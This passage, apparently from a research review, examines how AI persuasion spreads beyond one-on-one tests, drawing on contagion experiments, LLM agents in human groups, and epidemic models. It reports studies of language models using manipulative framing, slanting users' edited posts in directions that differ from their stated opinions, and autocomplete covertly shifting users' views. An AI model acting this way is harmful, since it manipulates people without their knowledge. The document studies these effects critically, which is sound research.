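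A replication found evidence of spillover, but less of it. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election with 15 million users matched to voting records. The team included Dean Eckles, one of the critics. The full treatment raised turnout by 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44) after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. Each close friend assigned a banner at the top of the page added about 0.10 points. The researchers estimated 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 indirect votes through friends, or two indirect votes for each direct one, compared with nearly five in 2010.

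Jones and colleagues again reshuffled the whole treatment and multiplied by the number of friends, so the replication shares some of the original's weaknesses. They also assigned some users to see, among their friends' ordinary posts, stories about who had voted. This had no detectable effect on those users' own close friends. The same news in a prominent banner did affect users' friends, although the banner also had a button for reporting a vote and a link to polling places.

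### Seeding schools and villages

Other researchers have intervened with a few people in a real community and measured the effects on everyone. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, in *Changing climates of conflict*, did this in 56 schools with 24,191 students. In randomly selected schools, they encouraged a random group of 20 to 32 students, around one in twenty, to take a public stand against conflict. They first found 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than in the control schools. Two years later, in *Correction* (2018), they reduced the estimate to 25% and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence that a small group can change a school's behaviour.

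Information seems to travel more reliably. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) told some residents of 521 villages in Haryana, India, about monthly immunization camps. In some villages they told randomly chosen people, and in others people villagers had named as good at passing on news. About 22% more children got vaccinated each month in the villages with nominated gossips than in the others. The number of people told did not explain the difference, so the gossips presumably reached more of their neighbours or were more convincing.

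Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2020) mapped social networks in 200 villages in Malawi, used threshold models to choose which farmers should learn about a new agricultural technology, and followed adoption for three years. The results fit a model in which many farmers need to learn from several people before they adopt. Beaman and colleagues conclude that a poor choice of initial farmers can therefore leave adoption permanently low.

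The most detailed of these experiments took place in the highlands of Honduras. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, mapped the friendships of 24,702 people in 176 villages. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and child health. The researchers randomly varied the share of households selected in each village, from none to all, and surveyed everyone, including people who received no visits.

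They also compared picking households at random with picking a random household and then visiting one of its friends. People with many friends appear on many friend lists, so the second method tends to find well-connected people without a map of the network. For 34 of the 117 outcomes, it was clearly more efficient and reached the same result with about 7 percentage points fewer of the village's households. After the researchers adjusted for how many visits households had actually received, the average reduction was about 3 points.

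The visits clearly affected the visited households on 33 of the 117 outcomes, but the researchers documented spillover to other households on only 18. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and some effects reached friends of friends. Raising the share of households visited improved practices more than other outcomes, as one would expect if people want to see several others doing something before they try it.

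One finding offers some support for individual tests. Outcomes that were easier to change also benefited more from choosing well-connected seeds, which Airoldi and Christakis interpret as larger spillover. But the correlation was only 0.20 across all outcomes and 0.44 for practices, so how easily people change would explain at most about a fifth of the differences in how much the choice of seeds mattered.

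Hsiao and Christakis (2026) conclude from three studies that choosing well-connected people as seeds can fail when they cluster together. Popular people tend to be friends with each other, and seeds in one tight circle reinforce each other but reach fewer new people. Choosing friends of random people avoids much of this problem because it scatters the seeds across the village.

### One source or several

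Most of these experiments did not control how many sources each person heard from, but *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) did. In a nationwide marketing campaign, the researchers randomly assigned people to have one or two friends whom the company encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. This let them test whether two friends reinforce each other or merely act as two independent chances to influence the person.

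The team found such reinforcement. *NetSI team awarded the 2026 James S. Coleman Award for Outstanding Article*, an announcement from the Network Science Institute, where two of the researchers work, calls the study rare experimental evidence for complex contagion. An encouraged friend might still not share the coupon, and an unencouraged one might, so *Appendix for Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) also examines the effect of encouragement alone and contamination between the groups.

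The table sorts the experiments by what they suggest about the number of sources people need.

| Experiment | What spread | Evidence on sources |
|---|---|---|
| Centola | Registration for a forum | One can be enough, but a second and third help |
| Lee and colleagues | A coupon for mobile data | Two friends reinforce each other |
| Beaman and colleagues | A farming technology | Many farmers need several |
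| Centola and colleagues | A name for a face | A minority must reach a critical size |
| Airoldi and Christakis | Health knowledge and practices | Knowledge may need one, practices several |
| Nickerson | Turnout | One housemate can be enough |
| Bond and colleagues | Turnout | Cannot tell, because nearly all friends received the message |

The first four rows favour complex contagion in the broad sense that extra sources have more effect than they would if each had an independent chance of causing adoption, or that change requires a critical mass. None shows that a single source generally has no effect. The turnout and health knowledge results are compatible with simple contagion, but Nickerson's turnout experiment could not have detected any benefit from a second source because each household had only one possible source.

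How much a test with one chatbot understates influence probably depends on what the chatbot is arguing for. Facts about a policy may pass from one person to the next, while joining a boycott, like adopting a new farming method, may take encouragement from several people.

### Whether changed opinions spread

Almost everything that spread in these experiments was a behaviour or a piece of information. Of the 117 outcomes in Honduras, 68 were about knowledge, 44 about practices and only five about attitudes. Those attitudes concerned health and family life, which people may discuss with neighbours more readily than party politics.

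Two experiments that did measure whether attitude changes spread had different results. Wilke, Green and Cooper (2020), in *A placebo design to detect spillovers from an education–entertainment experiment in Uganda*, showed villagers short dramas about violence against women, teacher absenteeism and abortion stigma. Several of the dramas had large effects on viewers' attitudes. The researchers also surveyed other people in the same villages and found little evidence that the changes had spread to them.

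In *No Need to Watch* (Druckman, Levendusky and McLain, 2018), some participants watched partisan television and then discussed the subject with people who had not. The conversations changed the opinions of those who had not watched, and the effect depended on whether the group contained supporters of one party or both.

One plausible reason for the difference is that Druckman and colleagues arranged the conversations, whereas the Ugandan villagers had to start their own. Persuasion tests and field experiments differ in the same way. People may be able to pass on a new opinion but seldom have occasion to. The two studies also differ in country, subject and medium, so they can't establish which difference was responsible.

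There is little evidence partly because it is expensive to collect. Turnout is in public records, so researchers can check whether a participant's housemate or friend voted without contacting them. To measure attitudes, researchers have to survey many friends. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment with a single survey needs about 140 people per group for a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect. If a tenth of that effect passes to each participant's friend, detecting it requires about 14,000 friends per group. An experiment with a few hundred friends could therefore miss this much spillover even if it were normal.

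Turnout might also be a poor guide to how opinions spread. Most people approve of voting, so a housemate has little reason to resist a reminder. Someone who comes home with a new view on immigration may meet an argument instead, and could return to their old view. Others may keep their new opinion to themselves, as the mock social media posts collected by Costello and colleagues suggest, in which case their friends can't pick it up from them.

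In the turnout studies, the total effect, counting the people whom recipients influenced, was about 1.6 times the direct effect in Nickerson's households, 3 times in the 2012 Facebook experiment and nearly 6 times in the 2010 one. If applied to the earlier city example, even the largest of these multipliers would raise the lasting effect from 0.075 points to only a little over 0.4 points.

That calculation assumes spillover grows in proportion to the number of people persuaded. Spillover did not grow this way in the naming experiment, where a minority just under a quarter of the group had almost no effect and a slightly larger one swayed nearly everyone. If some political norms work the same way, a multiplier estimated from a small campaign would badly underestimate the effect of a campaign large enough to pass the critical size.

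## Experiments that put AI agents into human groups

In the experiments on conventions, vaccination and voting, people influenced other people. More recently, researchers have added AI agents to such groups, using language models that write their own contributions and react to what others write. By studying the whole group, researchers can measure both the agents' effect on the people they interact with and what those people pass on to others.

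### Agreeing on how to describe a shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 players describe a tangram, a figure made of flat geometric pieces that can look like an animal or a person. In each of 40 rounds, the computer paired players at random and showed everyone the same tangram. Each player wrote one English sentence about it, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Players earned more money for closer matches and could lose money for poor ones, so they had a reason to settle on a common description.

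The researchers varied how many of the 24 players were agents. People knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones or how many. The agents' instructions explained the rules and told them to earn as many points as possible, without favouring any particular description.

The table shows how similar the players' sentences were in the last round, where 1 would mean identical.

| Agents | People | Rounds in which a person met an agent, on average | Final similarity |
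|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 14 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 21 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 31 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, more of them disrupted it, and a large majority restored agreement. But the groups with three and 18 agents settled on very different kinds of description. With three agents, players described a scene, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with 18 they listed parts, using words such as "triangle" and "square". Descriptions scored 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much they compared the shape to something real.

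The agents were all copies of one model, so their descriptions were alike from the start. Their descriptions also changed less than people's did over the 40 rounds. Someone in the group with 18 agents therefore kept seeing nearly the same sentence, and could earn money most easily by writing something similar. When the researchers used a weaker model, whose descriptions varied more from round to round, a group with eight agents reached a similarity of 0.73 instead of 0.53.

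The agents' words also spread further than people's, though by less than one of the paper's figures suggests. The paper reports that in the group with eight agents, the agents made up a third of the players and contributed 60.7% of the final words. But the formula behind that figure already adjusts for group size, so 50% would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head. On that reading, each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each person.

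Chen and colleagues argue that the agents changed the shared description through ordinary participation. The agents had no special role in the group and never argued for anything. Questionnaire answers support this. People in groups with more agents agreed less with the final description, so they had apparently gone along with it without being convinced. People were also about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description they thought an AI had written. However, they answered these questions after the game, and some may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the description.

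A one-on-one persuasion test would miss this kind of influence because it measures movement towards a position that the AI argues for, and these agents had no position. Pairing one person with one agent for 40 rounds might show how quickly their language converges, but not how the number of agents affects which side moves further. In the group with three agents, the agents seemed to move further towards the people's language than the people did towards the agents', while in groups with eight or more, the people moved further. Researchers also couldn't estimate the group effect by multiplying a one-on-one result by the number of conversations, because similarity rose, fell and rose again as people met more agents, and no fixed effect per conversation produces that pattern.

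The main weakness of the evidence is the small number of groups. Judging by the participant numbers, the researchers ran only one group for each share of agents. Players in a group influence each other, so a group of 24 is closer to one observation than to 24, and the paper's very small p-values are misleading. The disruption has some replication, because the researchers ran two more groups with eight agents of the same model. They told the agents to imitate their partners in one group and to stick to their own wording in the other, and similarity stayed low in both. The evidence for the recovery with 18 agents comes from one group, which included six people.

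The task also made people unusually easy to influence. Players had no reason to defend "rabbit" against "triangle", and they lost money by refusing to switch, as in the experiment on committed minorities. The result probably applies better to the words a team uses for a problem than to how its members vote.

### Passing statements through a network

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) chose a question on which people do have views, whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. They gave each position in a five-by-five grid a statement for or against the claim. A participant read the statements at one position and its neighbours, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. The new statement replaced the one at the participant's position, and a different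 participant took over that position in the next round. There were eight rounds.

The researchers filled one network with people and another with equal numbers of people and agents running on Grok. They scored each statement −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarization as the variance of these scores. Polarization ended at 0.45 in the human network and 0.20 in the mixed one. Statements denying the link to disease had disappeared from the mixed network by the end.

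Gaubert and colleagues call these results preliminary because they ran each of the two networks only once. They also ran a network of only agents 21 times, and the reported figures imply that its final polarization varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If networks that include people vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

The method doesn't yet measure persuasion. Participants were told to choose what they thought the group would accept, not what they believed, and each took part only once. That instruction may have produced some of the agreement. When the researchers told agents in the all-AI networks to give their own opinions instead, average polarization ended at 0.57, compared with 0.36 under the original instruction.

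### Whether manipulation passed from one user to another

If people who only read what other users wrote also changed, that would be more direct evidence of spillover. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) report such an effect in *When LLMs Manipulate*. Their 120 participants completed twelve tasks in which a language model gave either neutral advice or advice with manipulative framing, such as appeals to authority or urgency. Participants then read and commented on anonymous excerpts from earlier participants' accounts of their decisions. The paper concludes that manipulation spread between participants and that social connections amplified it by 23%.

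The researchers inferred that figure from a statistical model, not by comparing people who saw the excerpts with people who didn't. In the model, each participant's behaviour depended partly on the people whose accounts they had read, and the researchers used the weights on those connections to infer the social effect. Models of this type usually divide a fixed total weight among a person's connections, so the weights would be above zero even if nobody influenced anybody.

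The paper does not describe randomly assigning participants to see other people's accounts. A better test would randomly assign participants to read accounts either by people who had received manipulative advice or by people who had received neutral advice, then compare the two groups' decisions. The study is evidence that manipulative wording affects the people who read it, but not that the effect spreads to others.

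### Several agents talking to one person

The theory of complex contagion distinguishes the number of messages from the number of sources. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied this distinction to AI. The 93 people in the analysis talked with one, three or five agents about two social issues, one of which was whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads. Every participant got the same arguments, either all from one agent or from several agents that took turns, each with its own avatar. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the number of apparent sources.

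When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale. A single agent moved opinions 0.16 points away from its side, and five agents had no more effect than three. The 0.67-point advantage of three agents over one is imprecise because each group had only about 30 people, and its 95% interval runs roughly from 0.2 to 1.1 points. When the researchers analysed each issue separately, the advantage appeared on only one.

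People who faced several opposing agents reported more pressure to agree than people who faced one, but they didn't report significantly more influence from the agents' information. People may therefore count several AI systems as several sources when it comes to fitting in, even though Song and colleagues had told them that every speaker was an AI.

Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, found similar pressure in a pilot where 29 people talked with five agents about giving to charity. Eight of 13 people increased their donation when the agents had identities similar to their own, such as a similar age and occupation, compared with four of 16 when the agents had different identities. The pilot had no condition with one agent or none, so it can't show whether the number of agents mattered.

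An agent can also act as a fellow listener. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), an agent urged 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. For three-quarters of them, a second agent called Yuu also listened and began by raising doubts. Yuu then either agreed in the third of five exchanges or kept disagreeing to the end. Some participants chatted with Yuu beforehand.

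Participants' acceptance jumped when Yuu gave way, but the effect on their final attitudes was weaker. The table compares each version with having no second agent, in points on a five-point scale, calculated from the differences in the paper.

| Yuu's behaviour | Difference in attitude change |
|---|---|
| Chatted first, then gave way | +0.27 |
| Gave way without a chat | −0.16 |
| Chatted first, then held out | −0.36 |

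Only the last difference was statistically significant, so the evidence that a visible holdout weakens persuasion is stronger than the evidence that a visible convert strengthens it. A one-on-one test has no second listener, so it could overstate how persuasive a chatbot would be in a group chat where one member keeps objecting.

The procedure may also explain part of the jump in acceptance. Before the conversation, Sasaki and Inaba had participants practise judging whether an agent had accepted an argument, which probably drew their attention to what Yuu did. All three experiments measured people straight after a single session, so nobody knows whether the effect of extra agents fades faster or more slowly than the effect of one.

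### When every persuader pushes the same way

The agents in the description game were influential partly because they resembled each other. Similarity between persuaders matters even more in a large population. Influence is correlated when different people's persuaders tend to push in the same direction.

Suppose a million people each talk to a different persuader, and each persuader moves its listener 2 points, up or down at random. The pushes nearly cancel. The average of n such pushes typically differs from zero by about 2/√n points, which for a million people is

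2 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.002 points.

If all million people instead use one model that pushes everyone up 2 points, the average rises by 2 points, a thousand times as much. Even if the persuaders only partly agree, with 55% pushing up and 45% pushing down by the same 2 points, the average still rises by 0.2 points.

A one-on-one test would show a 2-point effect in all three cases, because it measures how far people move towards whichever side the persuader takes. Predicting the population effect also requires knowing which side the persuaders take across all their users. An effect this small is also easy to miss, since detecting it takes about 3,500 people per group, by the same calculation that gave 140 per group for a 10-point effect.

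Using several companies' models would reduce the correlation only if the models leaned in different directions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* by asking nine models from five families to write or improve social media posts on contested subjects. They told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning, then used text classifiers to score how strongly the old and new versions supported each side. The models shifted the posts in largely similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. These shifts may therefore not cancel out when people use different companies' assistants.

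Asking the models for their opinions would not reliably have revealed these slants. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the direction of its edits was only 0.41. The models expressed a favourable view of atheism, for example, but tended to edit posts against it.

A platform can also slant the text its users read in a common direction through its instructions to the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X that uses Grok to explain other people's posts. With X's published instructions, most of the claims Grok supplied for anti-abortion posts supported the post, compared with 35% for pro-choice posts. A guideline telling the model to challenge mainstream narratives accounted for much of the gap. Without it, the researchers found no statistically significant slant. They tested only 78 posts and did not measure the text's effect on readers.

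### Writing assistants as small, identical nudges

Millions of people already use AI to help them write, so the same slight slant in a writing assistant could reach many of them. A Cornell-led study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 tested such a slant. People answered survey questions about issues such as the death penalty while an autocomplete tool suggested text that favoured one side. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, their attitudes moved towards that side, even if they used none of the suggested text. Warning them about the bias beforehand or afterwards didn't prevent the shift.

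The researchers' second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions they had measured weeks beforehand. The control group's opinions did not shift, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. This makes it less likely that the people who saw the autocomplete suggestions already held different views.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* argues that many people using the same biased model could sway a whole population. The study it covers supports the claim that a biased model can influence individual users. Applying that result to a population is an extrapolation, because the deliberately biased tool might differ from commercial ones and the researchers didn't measure anyone the participants later talked to.

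In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants adopted only ideas they agreed with, but the opinionated AI assistant determined which ideas they saw. This suggests how people's views can shift without their accepting anything they disagree with. Someone with mixed feelings about the death penalty, for example, might agree with arguments on both sides but be shown only those on one side. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is not strictly causal.

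Assistants can also affect readers by changing what writers appear to think. Writers could correct a slant before publishing, but many may not bother. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions and received AI-written paragraphs expressing them. The researchers asked them to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the participants made changes only 23% of the time, and most were minor. Some paragraphs presumably needed no correction, but a small slant could easily have got through.

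Language models can shift what many people write in a common direction without favouring one political side. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of a language model increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on the question by nearly 70%. When models revised existing essays, they shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, while human revisions were smaller and more varied. The models changed the meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. If this happens widely, readers could come to think that other people's opinions are milder than they really are.

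Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out how slanted edits might build up as people read each other's posts. Everyone begins with an opinion and repeatedly updates it by averaging that starting opinion with the opinions in other people's posts, which an AI has edited. Let λ be the weight people put on their starting opinion. Each edit moves the opinion in a post a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a fixed point that depends on the AI. If everyone has the same λ and exerts as much influence as everyone else, the population's average eventually shifts by

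(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × the average shift from a single edit.

Suppose the average opinion is 40 on a 0–100 scale, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 60. A single edit then shifts the average by 2 points. If people put a weight of 0.3 on their starting opinion, the formula multiplies this by 1.9, for an eventual shift of 3.8 points. With a weight of 0.1, the eventual shift is 9.5 points. The shift grows because people respond to slanted posts, then write their own posts, which the AI slants again.

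In simulations on a real Twitter network where AI edited the posts of 60% of users, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the shift from a single edit. The editing slant also came from real data, but the users' opinions and how they changed were simulated. In the model, readers take an edited post as the author's real view and adjust to such posts in every round. The amplification would be smaller if readers discounted polished text or learned their friends' opinions mainly in person.

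## Epidemic models and simulated populations

A model borrowed from the study of infectious disease describes how many people an opinion reaches, rather than how far opinions move along a scale, as in the averaging model that Tsirtsis and colleagues used. The epidemic model's prediction depends mostly on the average number of people to whom each new adopter passes the opinion.

### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

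In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a model that divides a population of N people into three groups. Susceptible people (S) can catch the disease, infected people (I) can pass it on, and recovered people (R) can do neither. For an opinion, S counts the people who have not adopted it, I those who have adopted it and still talk about it, and R those who have adopted it but no longer bring it up. Three equations describe how the groups change over time:

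dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people each talkative adopter would win over per week if nobody else had adopted yet, and γ is the rate at which talkative adopters fall silent. The factor S/N is there because adopters increasingly meet people who have already adopted. If β is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, an adopter keeps talking for 10 weeks on average and wins over two people in that time. That is the reproduction number:

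R₀ = β/γ.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I. The number of people spreading the opinion therefore grows if R₀ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

The equations also give the final size, the share of the population that ever adopts. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time and leaves

dS/dR = −R₀S/N.

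If almost nobody had adopted at the start, the solution is S = N exp(−R₀R/N). The spread ends when nobody is talking about the opinion any more, and by then everyone who ever adopted it is in R. Let z be their share of the population. Then 1 − z = exp(−R₀z), which rearranges to

z = 1 − exp(−R₀z).

*The impact of spatial and social structure on an SIR epidemic* derives the same relation slightly differently. Because z is on both sides, the relation is easiest to solve by trial and error. For an R₀ of 2, putting 0.8 on the right gives 1 − exp(−1.6) = 0.798, so z is about 80%.

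The table shows the final size for several values of R₀, and what happens if each contact becomes 10% more persuasive.

| R₀ | Final size | R₀ after a 10% gain | New final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No large outbreak | 0.99 | No large outbreak |
| 1.0 | No large outbreak | 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 1.21 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 1.65 | 67% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 2.2 | 84% |
| 3.0 | 94% | 3.3 | 96% |

In a standard epidemic model, R₀ is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. Raising it by 10% increases the share of the population eventually infected by 18 percentage points if R₀ starts at 1, but by only two if it starts at 3. If opinions spread in a similar way, the same improvement in persuasiveness could change many people's minds on one subject and few on another.

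But the persuasiveness term in R₀ describes how well adopters convince their friends. A persuasion test measures how well a chatbot convinces its own users, which determines how many adopters there are at the start. A better chatbot would raise R₀ only if it also helped those users persuade others, for example by giving them arguments they can repeat or by writing their posts for them.

An R₀ above 1 doesn't guarantee a large outbreak, because the first few adopters may convince nobody. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, compared diseases that most patients pass on about equally with diseases that a few "superspreaders" transmit. With an R₀ of 1.5, one case starts an epidemic 58% of the time when patients transmit about equally, but only about 10% of the time with the level of superspreading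 they assumed. If a few people do most of the persuading, a message that could spread widely will usually fail to spread when a researcher tries it on one or two people.

Their method also shows how much one more adopter matters when an opinion is already spreading. At an R₀ of 1.1, a new adopter who talks about the opinion brings in about 10 others who would not otherwise have adopted it. At an R₀ of 2, the figure is 0.7, because most people this adopter reaches would have heard the opinion from someone else. A chatbot that promotes an already contagious opinion may therefore change the final outcome very little.

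### Multiplying a small effect

Most opinions don't sweep through a population, so the case below 1 is probably the more common one. It also works for opinions on a scale. Let r be the total number of points by which other people's opinions move for each point by which one person's has moved. One point of direct change produces r points among that person's contacts, then r² points among their contacts, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

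1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

If r is 0.5, the multiplier is 2, so the lasting effect of 0.075 points in the earlier city example becomes 0.15 points. If r is 0.9, the effect becomes 0.75 points. The effect would reach the 10 points of the original persuasion test if r were about 0.9925.

When r is near 1, a small error in measuring it can change the multiplier greatly. If a researcher estimated r at 0.95, give or take 0.04, the multiplier could be anywhere from 11 to 100. The formula also becomes inaccurate once an opinion reaches many people, because it ignores those who have already adopted it. If a chatbot directly converted 5% of a city and r were 0.99, the formula would put the total at 500% of the city. The epidemic equations, starting from the same 5%, give 28%.

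None of the persuasion experiments described so far measured r for opinions that people got from an AI. That would require following the participants' friends, and preferably the friends' friends as well. For now, one can only guess how many people a newly persuaded person talks to and how far each of them moves. If the person discusses the subject with four others, and each moves a tenth as far as the chatbot moved the first person, r is 0.4 and the multiplier is 1.7. If half those discussions never happen, r is 0.2 and the multiplier is 1.25.

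The turnout experiments can't supply a value for R₀. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced nearly five indirect votes for every direct one. If that ratio were R₀, about 99% of the population would eventually respond, but the message raised turnout by well under one percentage point. The estimate measures the effect of having a friend who received the message, and the extra voters had not necessarily received anything they could pass on. Any further spread also had to happen before the polls closed that evening.

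An r that is correct for the first step may not hold for later ones. Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, studied how social influence on retweeting weakens and similarity between users grows as a message travels further from its source. If r starts at 0.5 and halves with every step, the multiplier is 1.64, compared with 2 if r stays constant.

### Rumours

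In the epidemic model, people stop spreading an opinion at a fixed rate, as if they were recovering from flu. In 1964 Daryl Daley and David Kendall proposed instead that people stop spreading a rumour because it has become old news. A spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumour may conclude that it is no longer worth telling. Daley and Kendall called people who had stopped for this reason stiflers.

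Ducasse (2026), in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, sets out their equations and extends them. Write S, I and R as shares of the population, a for the rate of adoption and b for the rate of stifling. The first equation becomes dS/dt = −aSI, and the second becomes

dI/dt = aSI − bI(I + R).

The last term now contains I + R, the share of people who already know the rumour. That share is close to zero at the beginning, so almost nothing makes the spreaders stop, and the rumour always takes off. The final-size relation gives the same result, because it keeps its form but has 1 + a/b in place of R₀, and 1 + a/b can't fall below 1. If the adoption and stifling rates are equal, about 80% of people eventually hear the rumour. If stifling is ten times as fast as adoption, about 18% do.

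The rumour model has no threshold only if people stop spreading a rumour solely because it is no longer new. If they also forget, get bored or change their minds at a fixed rate, the threshold comes back. The follow-up surveys of people persuaded by AI suggest that changing back is common, so the epidemic model seems the safer guide for opinions. The rumour model suits striking news, which people can repeat without believing.

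Ducasse also put the model on a network of communities. If people judge how stale the opinion is only by their own community, it travels across the network like a wave and reaches every community. In simulations where people also considered more distant communities, the opinion sometimes settled in isolated bubbles. People who learned from the media that the opinion was common elsewhere stopped mentioning it locally, even though their neighbours had never heard it.

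### Fitting the models to misinformation

In *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020) estimated reproduction numbers from 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments about COVID-19 from the first six weeks of 2020. They counted a user as infected on first posting about the subject, then fitted the epidemic model and a simpler growth curve to the growth in the number of infected users. The table gives the range of R₀ from each.

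| Platform | Growth curve | Epidemic model |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.4–1.5 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Reddit | 1.4–1.5 | 2.4–2.8 |
| YouTube | 1.6–1.7 | 3.2–3.5 |
| Twitter | 1.7–2.1 | 4.0–5.1 |
| Instagram | 2.0–2.6 | 110–160 |

Cinelli and colleagues call the last figure unrealistic. The number of people posting on Instagram jumped so abruptly that the epidemic model could fit it only if each user infected more than a hundred others. The other rows are less extreme, but the choice of model can still more than double the Twitter estimate.

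A more basic problem is that users may have been responding to the news rather than to each other. Posting took off on all the platforms around 20 January, when the World Health Organization issued its first report on the outbreak. If a million people read the same news and post about it that week, posting rises steeply even if none of them influences another. The fitted model attributes all of that growth to contagion.

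Posting about a claim is also different from believing it. *Using Tweets to Understand How COVID-19–Related Health Beliefs Are Affected* fitted the same kind of model, and it too treated users as infected when they tweeted about a health belief and as recovered when they stopped. Someone who shares a false claim to mock it counts as infected, while someone who reads it, believes it and says nothing doesn't. A claim could therefore have an R₀ of 4 for posts and convince hardly anyone. A view can also spread between friends who never post about it, and an R₀ for posts would miss that.

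Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues built a more realistic model in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), in which a story spreads faster when accounts with many followers post about it and loses momentum over time. They fitted the model to 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 American election. The good fit is partly a result of selection, because they had first excluded bursts that the model could not reproduce.

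The team then simulated what would happen if users shared misinformation less often. Sharing 5% less reduced the total number of posts by 15%, 10% less reduced it by 26%, 20% less by 40%, and 40% less by 56%. The 15% estimate is imprecise, with an 89% interval of 3% to 24%. But the pattern is what one would expect if preventing one post also prevents those that would have followed from it.

The simple multiplier reproduces these results surprisingly well. With a constant r of 0.77, the four reductions would be 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. This value of r gives a multiplier of a little over 4, so about three-quarters of the posts would be responses to other posts. The estimate is back-calculated from simulated figures and concerns posts instead of opinions, but it gives some idea of how strongly people amplify content that has already gone viral. Typical content presumably has a much lower r.

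Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that small experiments can't simply be scaled up, partly because the most popular accounts have many millions of followers while most people have very few. Nobody has published a test of their interventions on a whole platform, so the simulated reductions remain predictions.

### Broadcasts that look like epidemics

A post can reach a million people through a long chain of friends, or because one celebrity shared it. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) introduced a measure, structural virality, to distinguish these cases. It is low when most people got the content directly from one source and high when the content passed along a long chain of people. They applied it to a billion events on Twitter in which users shared news stories, videos, images and petitions. Popular content spread in both ways and in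 many combinations of the two, but structural virality was typically low, even for the largest events, according to the abstract on HIVI's University of Luxembourg page, *Structural virality*.

An average over everyone who shared something hides this difference. Suppose a celebrity's post leads 1,000 people to share it, and each share leads to 0.2 more on average. In the end, 1,250 people have shared it. Including the celebrity, the average number of further shares per person is 1,250 ÷ 1,251, or almost exactly one. An analyst might conclude that the opinion is on the verge of an epidemic, even though r for ordinary users is only 0.2. The average is just below one for any cascade that has ended, whatever its shape, because everyone in it except the first person has exactly one source.

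If AI influence works mainly like a broadcast, individual tests become more useful. A popular assistant talks to millions of people directly, and with an r of 0.2, spread through their friends would add only a quarter to the direct effect. Multiplying effect, reach and persistence would then give a reasonable estimate. But Twitter shares are an imperfect guide to how AI influence spreads. Sharing a video takes a second and usually involves no persuasion, whereas a view on immigration may spread slowly through conversations that leave no record.

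The available records of how posts spread are incomplete. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains that X, Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon typically credit every share to the original author. If ten people pass a post along a chain, the data look the same as if all ten had shared it directly from the author. Researchers can try to reconstruct the chain from who follows whom and who posted when, but the paper warns that larger cascades leave more room for error.

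Even a perfect record might not reveal how something spreads. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared equally large cascades of true and false news. Their findings suggest that both spread by very similar mechanisms, and that false news is mainly more infectious. Larger cascades tend to be deeper and wider, so a difference in size alone can look like a difference in how the news spreads. The differences between videos, images, news and petitions did persist among cascades of equal size. Juul and Ugander also worked out when different spreading models produce cascades that differ only in size. In those cases, a cascade's shape alone does not reveal which model produced it.

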